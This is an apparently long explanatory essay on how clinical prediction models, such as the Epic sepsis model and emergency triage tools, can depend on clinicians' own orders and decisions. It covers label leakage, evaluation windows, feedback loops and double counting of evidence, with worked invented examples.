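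### How much of the fall comes from the orders?

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has at least two possible causes. The model may depend on the orders, or it may do worse earlier in the stay, when the patient is less ill and the record contains less. To tell these apart, Kamran and colleagues built a second logistic regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits, but not orders.

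| Window closes at | Epic model | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis criteria met | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First treatment-related order, or the criteria if earlier | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The model without orders also lost most of its modest ability to rank patients, with its AUROC falling by 0.09. If the earlier window lowered the Epic model's AUROC by the same amount, timing accounts for 0.09 of its 0.15 fall and the loss of orders for only 0.06. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways and changes in AUROC are not strictly additive. It may also understate the role of clinicians, because the comparison model may have lost some signs of their concern too. A nursing score contains a nurse's judgement, and vital signs are more up to date when a worried nurse has just taken them.

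Scarcer data clearly contributed to the Epic model's drop in performance. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first treatment-related order, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders available when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before the treatment-related orders than before the criteria were met, although the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. The amount of data therefore probably does not explain the whole drop.

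The AUROC of 0.47 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.48) is slightly worse than chance, so something must be pushing sepsis patients down the ranking. The most likely cause is that each stay was represented by its highest score, which favors patients with more scores because they have more chances of a high one. At Michigan, the median sepsis patient met the criteria after 5 hours, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours.

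An extreme case, a model that outputs a random number every 20 minutes, shows how large this effect could be. A sepsis patient followed for 5 hours gets 15 numbers, and a patient without sepsis followed for 86 hours gets 258. Each of the 273 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the highest belongs to the sepsis patient 15 times in 273, which gives an AUROC of about 0.05. If the window instead runs to discharge, the sepsis patient's median stay of 268 hours produces 804 numbers, and the same model gets an AUROC of about 0.76.

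Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, so the actual effect must be much smaller. It still works in the same direction, so it probably raised the 0.87 and lowered both the 0.62 and the 0.47. Its size also depends on when the researchers ended the window for patients who never had sepsis, which the article does not specify. If those windows ran until discharge, the mismatch was large.

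*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) measured the effect with a different model. The researchers trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV, a public set of American intensive care records, and applied it to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. To even out the windows, they paired each patient without sepsis with a random sepsis patient whose sepsis began by the time the first patient's record ended, and closed both windows at the same number of hours after admission. When they scored each stay by its highest prediction, this matching raised the AUROC by 0.08 in Berlin and by 0.04 on the American test data.

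Mismatched windows can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The same researchers tried evaluating the model on a single score per patient, taken six hours before the end of the window. Without matching, the scores for patients without sepsis came from shortly before they left intensive care or their seventh day ended, when most were stable and easy to recognise as low risk. Matching the windows lowered the AUROC on the American data by 0.14.

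If matching raised the Epic model's 0.47 by a similar 0.04 to 0.08, the result would be 0.51 to 0.55. This is only a rough estimate, because ward patients differ from intensive care patients and the mismatch at Michigan may have been larger. The share of sepsis cases flagged is more reliable because it depends only on the scores of sepsis patients, so the length of other patients' stays cannot affect it. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged one sepsis patient in five before anyone had placed a relevant order. Based on the published percentages, that is about 750 patients with sepsis, flagged alongside roughly 14,000 without it.

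The study therefore gives good evidence that the model rarely alerted clinicians before they acted. It gives weaker evidence that the model was copying them, because a model that was merely poor at detecting early sepsis would also have missed most of these patients.

An order is also an imperfect sign that a clinician has recognised sepsis, as Kamran and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a proxy. A quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the patient met the criteria. Some of those may have been meant to treat another infection or to prevent one after surgery. Closing the window at such an order excludes hours in which nobody suspected sepsis and a warning could have helped.

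### When the label contains the treatment

A sepsis label can also depend on what staff do, much as CONCERN's outcome included staff decisions to transfer patients. Under Sepsis-3, the current international definition, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in a standard score of organ failure. Blood pressure and laboratory values can show organ failure, but researchers who work from records usually have to infer suspicion of infection from a combination of antibiotics and laboratory cultures, both of which a clinician has to order.

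The Berlin dataset had no culture results, so the researchers inferred suspicion of infection from antibiotics alone, given at least once a day for three days or more. Only stays with such a course could count as sepsis. Of the 40,132 stays, 5,351 had one, and 4,134 of those were labelled as sepsis. A model whose only input was whether the patient had three days of antibiotics would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.98 on these data. That input would break the rule that a feature must exist before the decision, since nobody knows on the first day that the course will last for three. But the first dose is known on the first day, and a model that uses it is using part of the label as an input.

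This kind of label also affects which patients can count as correct detections. If staff miss a patient's sepsis and never give antibiotics, the patient is labeled as not having had sepsis. Flagging this patient would then count as a false positive. Under the Berlin rule, a patient who died after two days of antibiotics would not count as a case either. A model trained on these labels learns to give patients like these low scores.

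Kamran and colleagues reduced this problem by combining two definitions of sepsis. One, from the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. As a result, 228 of their sepsis cases never had any of the four treatment-related orders. The combined definition could still miss a patient if staff never ran the tests that would have shown organ dysfunction.

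The timing of a label can be as much of a problem as its content. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written case histories based on eight real sepsis patients. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that correctly predicted Sepsis-3 six hours ahead would still be an hour later than the average clinician in the survey, so predicting the official onset hours early may not help the patient. The real gap could be smaller, because clinicians may be quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than on a busy ward.

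### Epic's reply and later evaluations

In response to the Michigan study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows. The spokesperson said the published results included 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use.

These results, if they hold up, do not contradict the Michigan figures. An alert could save lives even if it always came after the first order, for example by getting antibiotics from the pharmacy to the bedside faster. A hospital that introduces a sepsis alert often retrains its staff and changes its procedures at the same time, and those changes might help patients regardless of what the score is based on. The evidence that alerts speed up treatment is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and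 colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics with the Epic model.

A more recent preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, also favours Epic. It compared 86,884 hospital encounters between June 2023 and August 2024, before one health system showed the scores to clinicians, with 14,254 from the four months afterwards. The researchers used models trained on the earlier period to estimate what would have happened in the later one if clinicians had not seen the scores. They expected 1.82% of patients to die in hospital, and 1.21% did. Antibiotic use was 43.5%, compared with an expected 47.0%.

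The drop in deaths looks too large for a sepsis alert to have caused. Hospital deaths fell by a third, and sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the figure Kamran and colleagues give, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. The two periods may also contain different kinds of patient. The study counted about 195 encounters a day in the earlier period and about 111 in the later one, a big change for a single health system. It also had no comparison group of similar patients treated over the same months without the scores, so the researchers could not rule out other changes at the hospitals as the cause.

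TechTarget describes a broader review by researchers at Northwell Health, covering 22 independent evaluations of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025. The evaluations included 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and no tool had an average AUROC above 0.79. Such an average is of little use for judging early warning unless the reader knows when each study stopped counting predictions. At Michigan, the Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 depending on that cutoff.

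The Michigan scores are also at least five years old, and a vendor can change a model's inputs between versions. A hospital that runs the model today would need to ask Epic whether its installed version still uses antibiotic orders as an input. It could then repeat the Michigan analysis on its own patients, with matched windows.

### What to ask of a new model

Research guidelines already cover part of this. The items in TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models, include defining each predictor and stating how and when researchers measured it. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies, includes a question about whether the predictors would be available when clinicians are meant to use the model. Kapoor and Narayanan had complained in 2023 that reporting standards often failed to deal with leakage. They proposed a 21-question form on which researchers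 must argue that their model is free of leakage.

A reviewer who asks only about availability would catch the culture count from day six but miss an antibiotic order that feeds into a score 20 minutes later, because the order is available by then. To catch the order, the reviewer would also have to ask how the model performs on predictions made before anyone responded to the condition. The developer can answer by ending the evaluation window at several points, as Kamran and colleagues did, and giving patients without the condition windows of similar length. Reporting the share of cases flagged in each window, as well as the AUROC, guards against the problem with maximum scores. The developer can also test a process-only baseline in the same windows.

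*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* instead recommends assessing every hourly prediction separately to avoid the problem with maximum scores. Each prediction is judged by whether sepsis begins within the next few hours. This is closer to how staff would see the scores in practice, and in Berlin the results barely changed when the researchers matched the windows. But it does not address label leakage unless the developer also excludes the hours after clinicians have responded.

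Developers can also try to keep treatments out of a model's inputs. Pulick, Carey and colleagues did this to prevent label leakage in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, which describes models that suggest treatments for ward patients who are getting worse. The models make their predictions when an existing early warning score, based on demographics, vital signs and laboratory results, rises into its top 5%, so the timing does not depend directly on a doctor's order.

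The researchers also avoided using treatment as the label. Physicians read the charts of 3,995 patients and identified 2,480 who had truly deteriorated. For each of those patients, the physicians recorded which treatments would have been lifesaving, including any that the patient had died too soon to receive. The researchers argue that without this review, a model can only learn to imitate current practice. But the review is laborious, and a hospital cannot have physicians read every chart in a dataset the size of Michigan's.

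Even with this design, some versions of the models received information about patients' care, because their inputs marked each missing measurement that the researchers had filled in.

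## What happens when the system replaces the clinician whose activity it reads?

Kamran and colleagues discarded every score that came after a clinician had acted, but the clinicians were still on the ward. Some hospitals and health services now run software before any clinician has assessed the patient. At that point, a model that learned from clinicians' orders has no orders to use.

### The chest-pain model at the front door

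In the earlier invented example, clinicians ordered a troponin test for 270 of 1,000 people with chest pain, and the risk of a heart attack was 33% with an order and 1.4% without one. Suppose a hospital fits a model to these records with the order as its only input, then uses it to sort patients at the entrance. Nobody has ordered a test yet, so every patient counts as "no order" and gets a score of 1.4%. The model predicts about 14 heart attacks among 1,000 people when there are 100. Since everyone has the same score, its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't help decide who should go first.

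The fault lies in the deployment, because the relation the model learned was correct in the original department. In that department's records, "no order" meant that a clinician had seen the patient and decided against the test. At the entrance, no clinician has seen the patient yet, but the software stores the same zero. Testing the model on more records from the original department would not reveal the problem.

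The developer could treat the order as unknown instead. Since 27% of patients eventually get one, each patient's risk would be

0.27 × 33.3% + 0.73 × 1.4% = 10%

This gives the right total of 100 heart attacks, but everyone is still tied.

A real model would have other inputs, such as age and pulse, and could still rank patients by those. But the developer fitted their weights with the troponin order included. If doctors order troponin mostly for older patients, the model may have given the order some of the weight that age would otherwise have had, and it will then underweight age when patients arrive. Refitting the model without the order would work better.

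Models fitted to real records also predict lower risk for untested patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a model to pneumonia patients' records, which included blood urea nitrogen, a test that can show kidney damage. Most patients had a value of 0, which meant that staff had not done the test or had assumed the result was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk of death, which suggested to the researchers that doctors do not usually order the test for people who look healthy.

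Heart rate had the same code for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital connected this model to a monitor at its entrance, the model would receive rates such as 70 or 80, which never appeared in its training data.

A hospital can look for such problems in a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but staff do not see its scores. *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 paper on a framework for running custom models inside a hospital's record system, describes a silent trial of 12 models. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower in the trial than on past records. One possible reason the paper gives is that some data that seemed available in the archive were not accessible in live use. The front-door model is an extreme case of such missing data.

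### Fewer checks, fewer traces

Replacement can also be partial. Suppose nurses stay on the ward, but a score that counts their bedside checks, as CONCERN does, now determines how often they visit each patient. The hospital lets them check low-scoring patients every eight hours instead of every four. A patient who scores low at noon gets fewer checks that afternoon, which helps keep her score low in the evening. If her blood pressure starts to fall at 1 pm, a nurse will find out at 8 pm instead of 4 pm.

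Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, call this kind of loop an "awareness deadlock". In their version, a model rates a patient as low risk because nobody has ordered a test, and the score falsely reassures the clinician, who delays the test further. They argue that such a model would be worse than nothing. One of their examples is a sepsis model with a reported AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. Its developers replaced every missing value with −9,999, which gave untested patients an impossibly reassuring lactate level.

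Evidence supports some parts of this loop. The blood urea example shows that a model can learn to treat untested patients as low risk. Tests can also come late for patients who need them. About a third of the septic patients in one of Prasad and colleagues' samples waited more than an hour for a lactate test or never had one, and a model that relied on lactate would have had no result to use during that time.

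Some evidence also suggests that scores change what staff do. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) compared 180 days before and after three American emergency departments introduced a triage tool. The share of patients whom nurses assigned to the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Several of the researchers work for the vendor, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The shift may also have been an improvement. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation, apparently of the same tool, in which nurses using it more accurately identified patients who needed critical care.

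The complete loop is still hypothetical. Prasad and colleagues did not observe clinicians delaying tests because of a low score, and Levin and colleagues studied costs and patient flow. So neither study shows that low-scoring patients were harmed by missed checks.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm a group of patients once doctors act on it and still rank patients well afterwards. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients die, and the deaths seem to confirm the prediction. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

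In the loop with missed checks, by contrast, the extra deaths would occur among patients with low scores, which should make the model look worse. But a model can also look worse when its warnings help clinicians prevent the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians treat the patients it flags, their blood pressure never falls, and the warnings look like false alarms.

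AUROC sometimes cannot distinguish these two effects. In this invented example, a model gives 800 patients a low score and 200 a high one.

| | Deaths among 800 low scorers | Deaths among 200 high scorers | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before staff see the scores | 16 | 40 | 56 | 0.77 |
| Staff neglect low scorers | 24 | 40 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Staff rescue high scorers | 16 | 28 | 44 | 0.73 |

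The AUROC falls to 0.73 whether the model causes eight deaths or prevents twelve. To tell which happened, a hospital would need to compare deaths in each score group with deaths among similar patients whose scores staff could not see. A silent trial would not reveal either effect, since both depend on staff acting on the scores. Counting deaths works only because hospitals record nearly all of them, whereas a diagnosis can go unrecorded if nobody orders the test.

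Software can also replace the staff whose activity a model uses as a signal. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. If a hospital did this while using another model that treated nurses' call notes as a sign of concern, that model could lose much of its input even though patients' health had not changed.

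### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A prediction can depend on clinicians even if none of its inputs is a process feature. Caruana and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

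Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually admitted them directly to intensive care, where the treatment was effective enough to lower their death rate below that of other patients. A system that used this pattern to decide on admissions might have sent them home. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. This explanation came from doctors on the project, who thought it probable. It is very plausible, but neither account describes a test of it.

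A prognosis is a forecast of what will happen to a patient, and it assumes the care that produced the data. Let X be what the model knows about a patient and a the care the patient receives. The model learns

P(death | X) = Σₐ P(death | X, a) × P(a | X)

P(death | X) is an average of the risk under each kind of care, weighted by how often patients with the same X received it. But to decide whether to send someone home, a hospital needs P(death | X, sent home), which is only one part of that average.

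Suppose 95% of pneumonia patients with asthma get intensive care and 6% of them die, while the other 5% get ordinary care and 30% of them die. Their overall death rate is 7.2%. Suppose also that 11% of patients without asthma die overall, and 10% of those who get ordinary care. A model will correctly learn that asthma patients die less often. Yet if everyone got ordinary care, asthma patients would die three times as often as the others, assuming that the few who got it were typical.

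Whether the learned pattern is a mistake therefore depends on how people use the model. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the lower figure for asthma patients, because they will continue to get intensive treatment. The figure becomes dangerous when it determines whether they get that treatment.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. The team decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could see what else they had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to records of 14,199 of the project's patients. It had also learned the asthma rule, and it predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect these patterns have the same cause as the asthma rule. An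 expert can delete or redraw such a rule in a readable model, but only after recognising it. Caruana also warns that removing the asthma variable does not solve the problem, probably because other inputs, such as wheezing, can partly substitute for it.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues contrast prognosis with diagnosis. Whether a patient is having a heart attack generally does not depend on what the doctor believes, but whether the patient survives may depend on the doctor recognising it. In their data on hospital charges, a model trained only on heart attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than a model trained on everyone. Using the better model requires first knowing which patients are having heart attacks, but the researchers selected them by billing category, which hospitals normally assign after discharge. The pneumonia project similarly depended on doctors, who had already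 diagnosed pneumonia in every patient in its data.

### Predicting sepsis before anyone suspects it

Models can still make some predictions without a clinician's suspicion. Prasad and colleagues built models to identify sepsis at triage, before doctors had ordered any tests. The simplest used age, sex, vital signs and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness. The researchers called these "bland" data because nearly every patient has them. In a test group of 499 patients, this model had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for a standard bedside sepsis score.

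A second model added whether the patient had a major long-term illness and the answers to three yes-or-no questions. These covered fatigue or confusion, symptoms that together suggest a bacterial infection, and any concern about such an infection documented before the patient arrived. The AUROC rose to 0.83. A model with 24 inputs did no better (0.82). On later patients from four hospitals, the simplest model scored between 0.74 and 0.79 and the second model between 0.78 and 0.83. The researchers did not formally test whether the improvement could be due to chance.

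The 0.83 is probably optimistic for triage in practice. Chart reviewers answered the questions, and although they could not see test results or outcomes, they had the triage note and the emergency clinician's first account of the illness, so some of their information may have come from an interview that takes place after triage. A busy nurse might also answer less carefully, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that staff may tire of the prompts.

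False alarms would also be common. The researchers added patients who were likely to have sepsis to their samples, which inflates the share of correct alarms. In the randomly chosen part of the later samples, 16 of about 400 patients had sepsis. At its lower alert threshold, the model with added questions flagged an average of 79% of patients with sepsis and 33% of those without it across the hospitals. These figures imply that about one alarm in 11 would be correct. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the models tended to rank the random patients more accurately.

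Prasad and colleagues suggest using the simplest model to prompt staff to consider a lactate test or to repeat the vital signs within an hour. This could help prevent the deadlock, because a high score leads staff to collect the missing information and a low score does not depend on whether they have ordered tests.

### Current systems and their inputs

Several systems already work before a clinician has assessed the patient, or while a triage nurse is doing so. Besides the tool that Levin and colleagues studied, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026) describes another, in nine emergency departments in Shanghai. England's health service is adding a triage tool to its app and expects to offer it to all users by April 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. Researchers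 at the University of California San Diego have built a chatbot for patients deciding whether to seek care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers health questions from the public, in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*.

| System | Inputs | Who acts on the result |
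|---|---|---|
| Three US emergency departments | Age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems | Triage nurse |
| Nine Shanghai emergency departments | Vital signs, text of the main complaint | Triage nurse |
| NHS App | Answers to questions that adapt to earlier answers | Patient or clinician |
| San Diego chatbot | Age, sex, answers to questions from medical flowcharts | Patient |
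| ChatGPT Health | The user's description, plus any records the user uploads | Patient |

None of these descriptions lists new test orders, note length or charting frequency. A few of the inputs still reflect earlier decisions by other people, such as someone's decision to call an ambulance or a doctor's diagnosis of each active medical problem.

Models that use early information can rank patients fairly well. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adults at first contact with an emergency department and found an AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. They caution that this result does not show that the models improve patient outcomes or are ready for routine use.

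Adding a nurse's impression to a model's prediction does not always help, either. Nover and colleagues (2025), in a study summarised by epocrates, asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a model 85.4%, and combining the two did not improve on the model alone. But admission is a staff decision, so this does not show that nurses add nothing when the task is to recognise serious illness.

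### Imitating an expert who is not there

A defender of process features could reply that software may legitimately imitate expert triage where no expert is present. A rural clinic may have no experienced doctor at night, but hospital records contain millions of decisions by experienced doctors. Ignoring those decisions would discard some of the best available evidence of how experts judge risk.

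This is a good argument for using past orders in training. A developer could train a model to predict, from a patient's age, vital signs and description of the pain, whether an experienced doctor would order troponin. A clinic with no doctor could then use the prediction to decide whom to test or transfer first. The orders would be training labels, so the model would not need them as inputs at the clinic.

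How well this approach works depends on whether the model has the information the doctors used. Suppose the doctors in the chest-pain example ordered the test based on age and the description of the pain. A model with both could pick out roughly the same 270 patients, including most of the 90 with heart attacks. But if the doctors ordered it because some patients looked grey and sweaty, and the clinic doesn't record this, the model can only give everyone a 27% chance of an order. Its estimate of heart attack risk is then 10% for every patient again, so it can't rank them.

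A system that imitates a clinician's judgement therefore needs inputs from which someone could form that judgement. It can't rely on test orders that would exist only after a clinician had made it. The order field is empty for every patient on arrival, so it can't help distinguish one patient from another.

The San Diego chatbot imitates expert triage by asking questions from 100 flowcharts developed by the American Medical Association. In more than 30,000 simulated conversations, it chose the right flowchart about 84% of the time and followed the steps with over 99% accuracy. Real patients may give worse answers than simulated ones. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* quotes a campaigner who warned that people who are in pain or confused could misreport their symptoms to the NHS tool. Clinicians will review all of that tool's advice during its trial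 and can override it.

A triage system can misjudge urgency even when its inputs are suitable. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health on 960 scenarios based on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. The descriptions presumably contained the important facts, but ChatGPT Health still rated 48% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. The lead researcher said it did well on textbook emergencies, such as strokes, but struggled when the danger was less obvious.

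Some process features are still usable when a patient arrives, because another clinician has already assessed the patient. One example is a family doctor's referral letter, which Prasad and colleagues draw on when they ask whether a concern was documented before arrival. To use these features safely, a developer should train the model on records as they stood when patients arrived, and store "not yet assessed" separately from "assessed, no test needed". Otherwise, the model could treat a patient who is still waiting as one whom a doctor has already cleared.

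## What can a score based on a clinician's own actions tell that clinician?

On an ordinary ward, the clinicians who read a score also write the orders it is based on. The model has the inputs it needs, but the clinician reading the score may already know everything she could learn from them.

### Looking over the shoulder

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether machine learning models are standing on clinicians' shoulders or looking over them. A model trained on past records learns what usually happened to patients after a clinician took a particular action. Its prediction therefore describes the average patient whose clinician took the same action, and the clinician reading it may have already worked out that prediction before she acted.

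The argument applies only if the score's accuracy comes mainly from the actions and its reader took those actions or knows the reasons for them. She must also have given her suspicion its proper weight. If she had forgotten it or underestimated the risk it implied, the score could still help her.

Such a score could also do harm. In the case mentioned earlier, a worrying test comes back normal but the score stays high because the doctor ordered the test. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think the model is unlikely to be accurate until it receives data on her next actions. Meanwhile, she may depart from her usual practice to find out why the patient is supposedly at high risk. If the score reflects only a suspicion she has already dropped, she will find nothing, and if the model also counts her extra tests, they could keep the score high.

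A model that also used the test result would lower its estimate after a normal result if it had learned from many patients with the same order and result. The case therefore shows a risk of models that depend mainly on orders.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*Double counting* means treating a score as new evidence when it repeats evidence its user has already considered. The invented chest-pain example shows how large the error can be. Before the examination, a patient's risk of a heart attack is 10%. Clinicians order troponin for 90% of patients who are having a heart attack and 20% of those who are not, so an order has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5. For simplicity, suppose the order conveys everything the doctor learned from her examination.

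Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Each piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

| Step | Odds multiplied by | Odds of a heart attack | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the examination | | 0.11 (1 to 9) | 10% |
| After the examination, when she orders troponin | 4.5 | 0.50 (1 to 2) | 33% |
| After the score, treated as a repeat | 1 | 0.50 (1 to 2) | 33% |
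| After the score, treated as independent | 4.5 | 2.25 (9 to 4) | 69% |

The model uses the order and gives the patient a score of 33%. This is well above the usual 10%, so the doctor takes it as a second opinion that agrees with hers. If she multiplies her own odds by 4.5 again, she reaches 69%, though nobody has learned anything new about the patient. At that rate, she would expect 187 heart attacks among the 270 patients with an order, when there are 90.

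The same mistake can make her too confident that a patient is well. Patients without an order have a 1.4% risk of a heart attack, but if she counts the missing order twice, her estimate falls to 0.17%. She would then expect about one heart attack among those 730 patients, but there are 10. This is probably the worse error in triage, because nobody is investigating these patients.

Suppose the troponin result comes back normal and this multiplies the odds by 0.05. The doctor's estimate falls from 33% to 2.4%. A score that ignores the result stays at 33%, and if she counts that score as independent evidence, her estimate rises back to 10%, where it was before she examined the patient.

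Double counting can leave the AUROC unchanged. In this example, patients with an order rank above patients without one whether the doctor estimates their risks at 33% and 1.4% or at 69% and 0.17%, so the AUROC is 0.85 either way. To detect the double counting, a hospital would have to compare the estimates with how often heart attacks occurred.

A doctor who instead averaged her estimate with the score would stay at 33%. The error comes from treating agreement as confirmation when the two estimates don't come from separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, while flags from both, based on independent evidence, mean an 83.1%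 chance. If the system just copied the doctor's flag, the doctor would see the same two flags, but the chance would still be 6.5%.

Published accuracy figures can lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system* reports a positive likelihood ratio of 13 in validation for a system that predicts severe sepsis. If 5% of patients develop the condition, an alert with that ratio raises the risk to 41%. But a doctor who already put the risk at 41%, because of the same signs the system used, would wrongly arrive at 90% if she multiplied her odds by 13. A likelihood ratio calculated over all patients doesn't show how much an alert adds when a doctor already suspects sepsis.

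### Adding the user's knowledge to the test

The earlier test for new information asked whether process features P help to predict the outcome Y when the recorded patient state X is known. To judge a score for a particular user, the condition also has to include K, which is whatever that user already knows:

I(Y; P | X, K) > 0

This version is an explanatory aid, not an established measure in triage research, though it follows closely from a definition by Amin and colleagues. They define the marginal value of an AI signal as how much it reduces a person's expected loss when added to her own information, assuming that she uses both perfectly. For a yes-or-no outcome scored by log loss, they show that a signal's value is its mutual information with the outcome. The marginal value is then the mutual information conditional on the person's knowledge, which takes the place of X and K.

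If K already determines P, the expression is zero. In the chest-pain example, a person who knows only that the patient has chest pain starts with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and learning about the order reduces that by 0.14 bits. The doctor who placed the order learns nothing new from it. A developer therefore can't tell whether an order is informative without specifying who will use the score, because someone other than that doctor may not know about the order or what prompted it.

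K is hard to measure because much of it is never written down. The test also assumes that the user remembers everything she has seen and draws every correct conclusion from it, so a score could fail the test and still help a tired doctor who had overlooked something she knew.

### How people combine a score with their own judgement

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found evidence of double counting in an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The researchers attribute the AI predictions' lack of benefit to radiologists giving them too little weight and treating them as statistically independent of their own information.

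These errors can partly cancel. If the doctor in the chest-pain example gave the score half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale, she would multiply her odds by 2.1, the square root of 4.5, and reach 51%, which is still too high but better than 69%. Underweighting does more harm when a score contains new information. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reports another experiment on AI advice, also found that participants kept some weight on their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

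Amin and colleagues analyse mathematically when double counting outweighs the benefit of new information. They model evidence as a large pool of equally informative cues, some available to the human and some to the AI. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. They consider a person who knows how reliable each source is but wrongly assumes the sources are independent.

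This person always benefits from the AI when the overlap is below one half. Above one half, the AI makes her decisions worse unless its signal is precise enough. The paper plots a case in which her own cues are as informative as her prior knowledge. In that case, with an overlap of two-thirds, the AI's signal helps only if it is at least two-thirds as precise as her own cues. With an overlap above three-quarters, the person and the AI together never outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

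If a clinician remembers the reasons for her actions, a score made only from those actions contains nothing new to her, so its overlap is one. The paper's formula then implies that the score always makes her estimates worse. It could help only if it were more precise than everything she already knew, and it contains only part of that. Better modelling would not solve this, because an AI that draws more cues from the same pool picks up familiar and new ones in about the same proportions as before.

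The result depends on the simplifying assumption that users ignore the overlap completely, but real clinicians may learn when to discount a score. Amin and colleagues suggest that training and better interfaces could reduce the error.

Agarwal and colleagues go further, arguing that unless people can correct their errors, it is best to give each case either to a human or to AI, and rarely to a human assisted by AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and Eric Topol also propose clearly separate roles for humans and AI, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025). A score based on a clinician's actions can't take over a case in this way, because it can't be calculated until she has acted.

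### A hip-fracture model that used the hospital's decisions

Even a model that receives only a medical image can depend on how the hospital handled the patient. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in the Mount Sinai health system in New York. About 3% showed a fracture. They trained one model to detect fractures from the images. They also trained separate models to predict five facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's process from the same images.

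The image model detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. Other models could almost perfectly identify the scanner that took the image, and could also tell whether staff had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79). An X-ray doesn't show an order's priority directly. One plausible explanation is that hospitals send urgent patients to different departments, which use different scanners.

To find out whether the fracture model relied on such differences, the researchers built matched test sets. For each X-ray with a fracture, they chose one without a fracture that was as similar as possible on certain variables.

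| How the researchers chose X-rays without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on those and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

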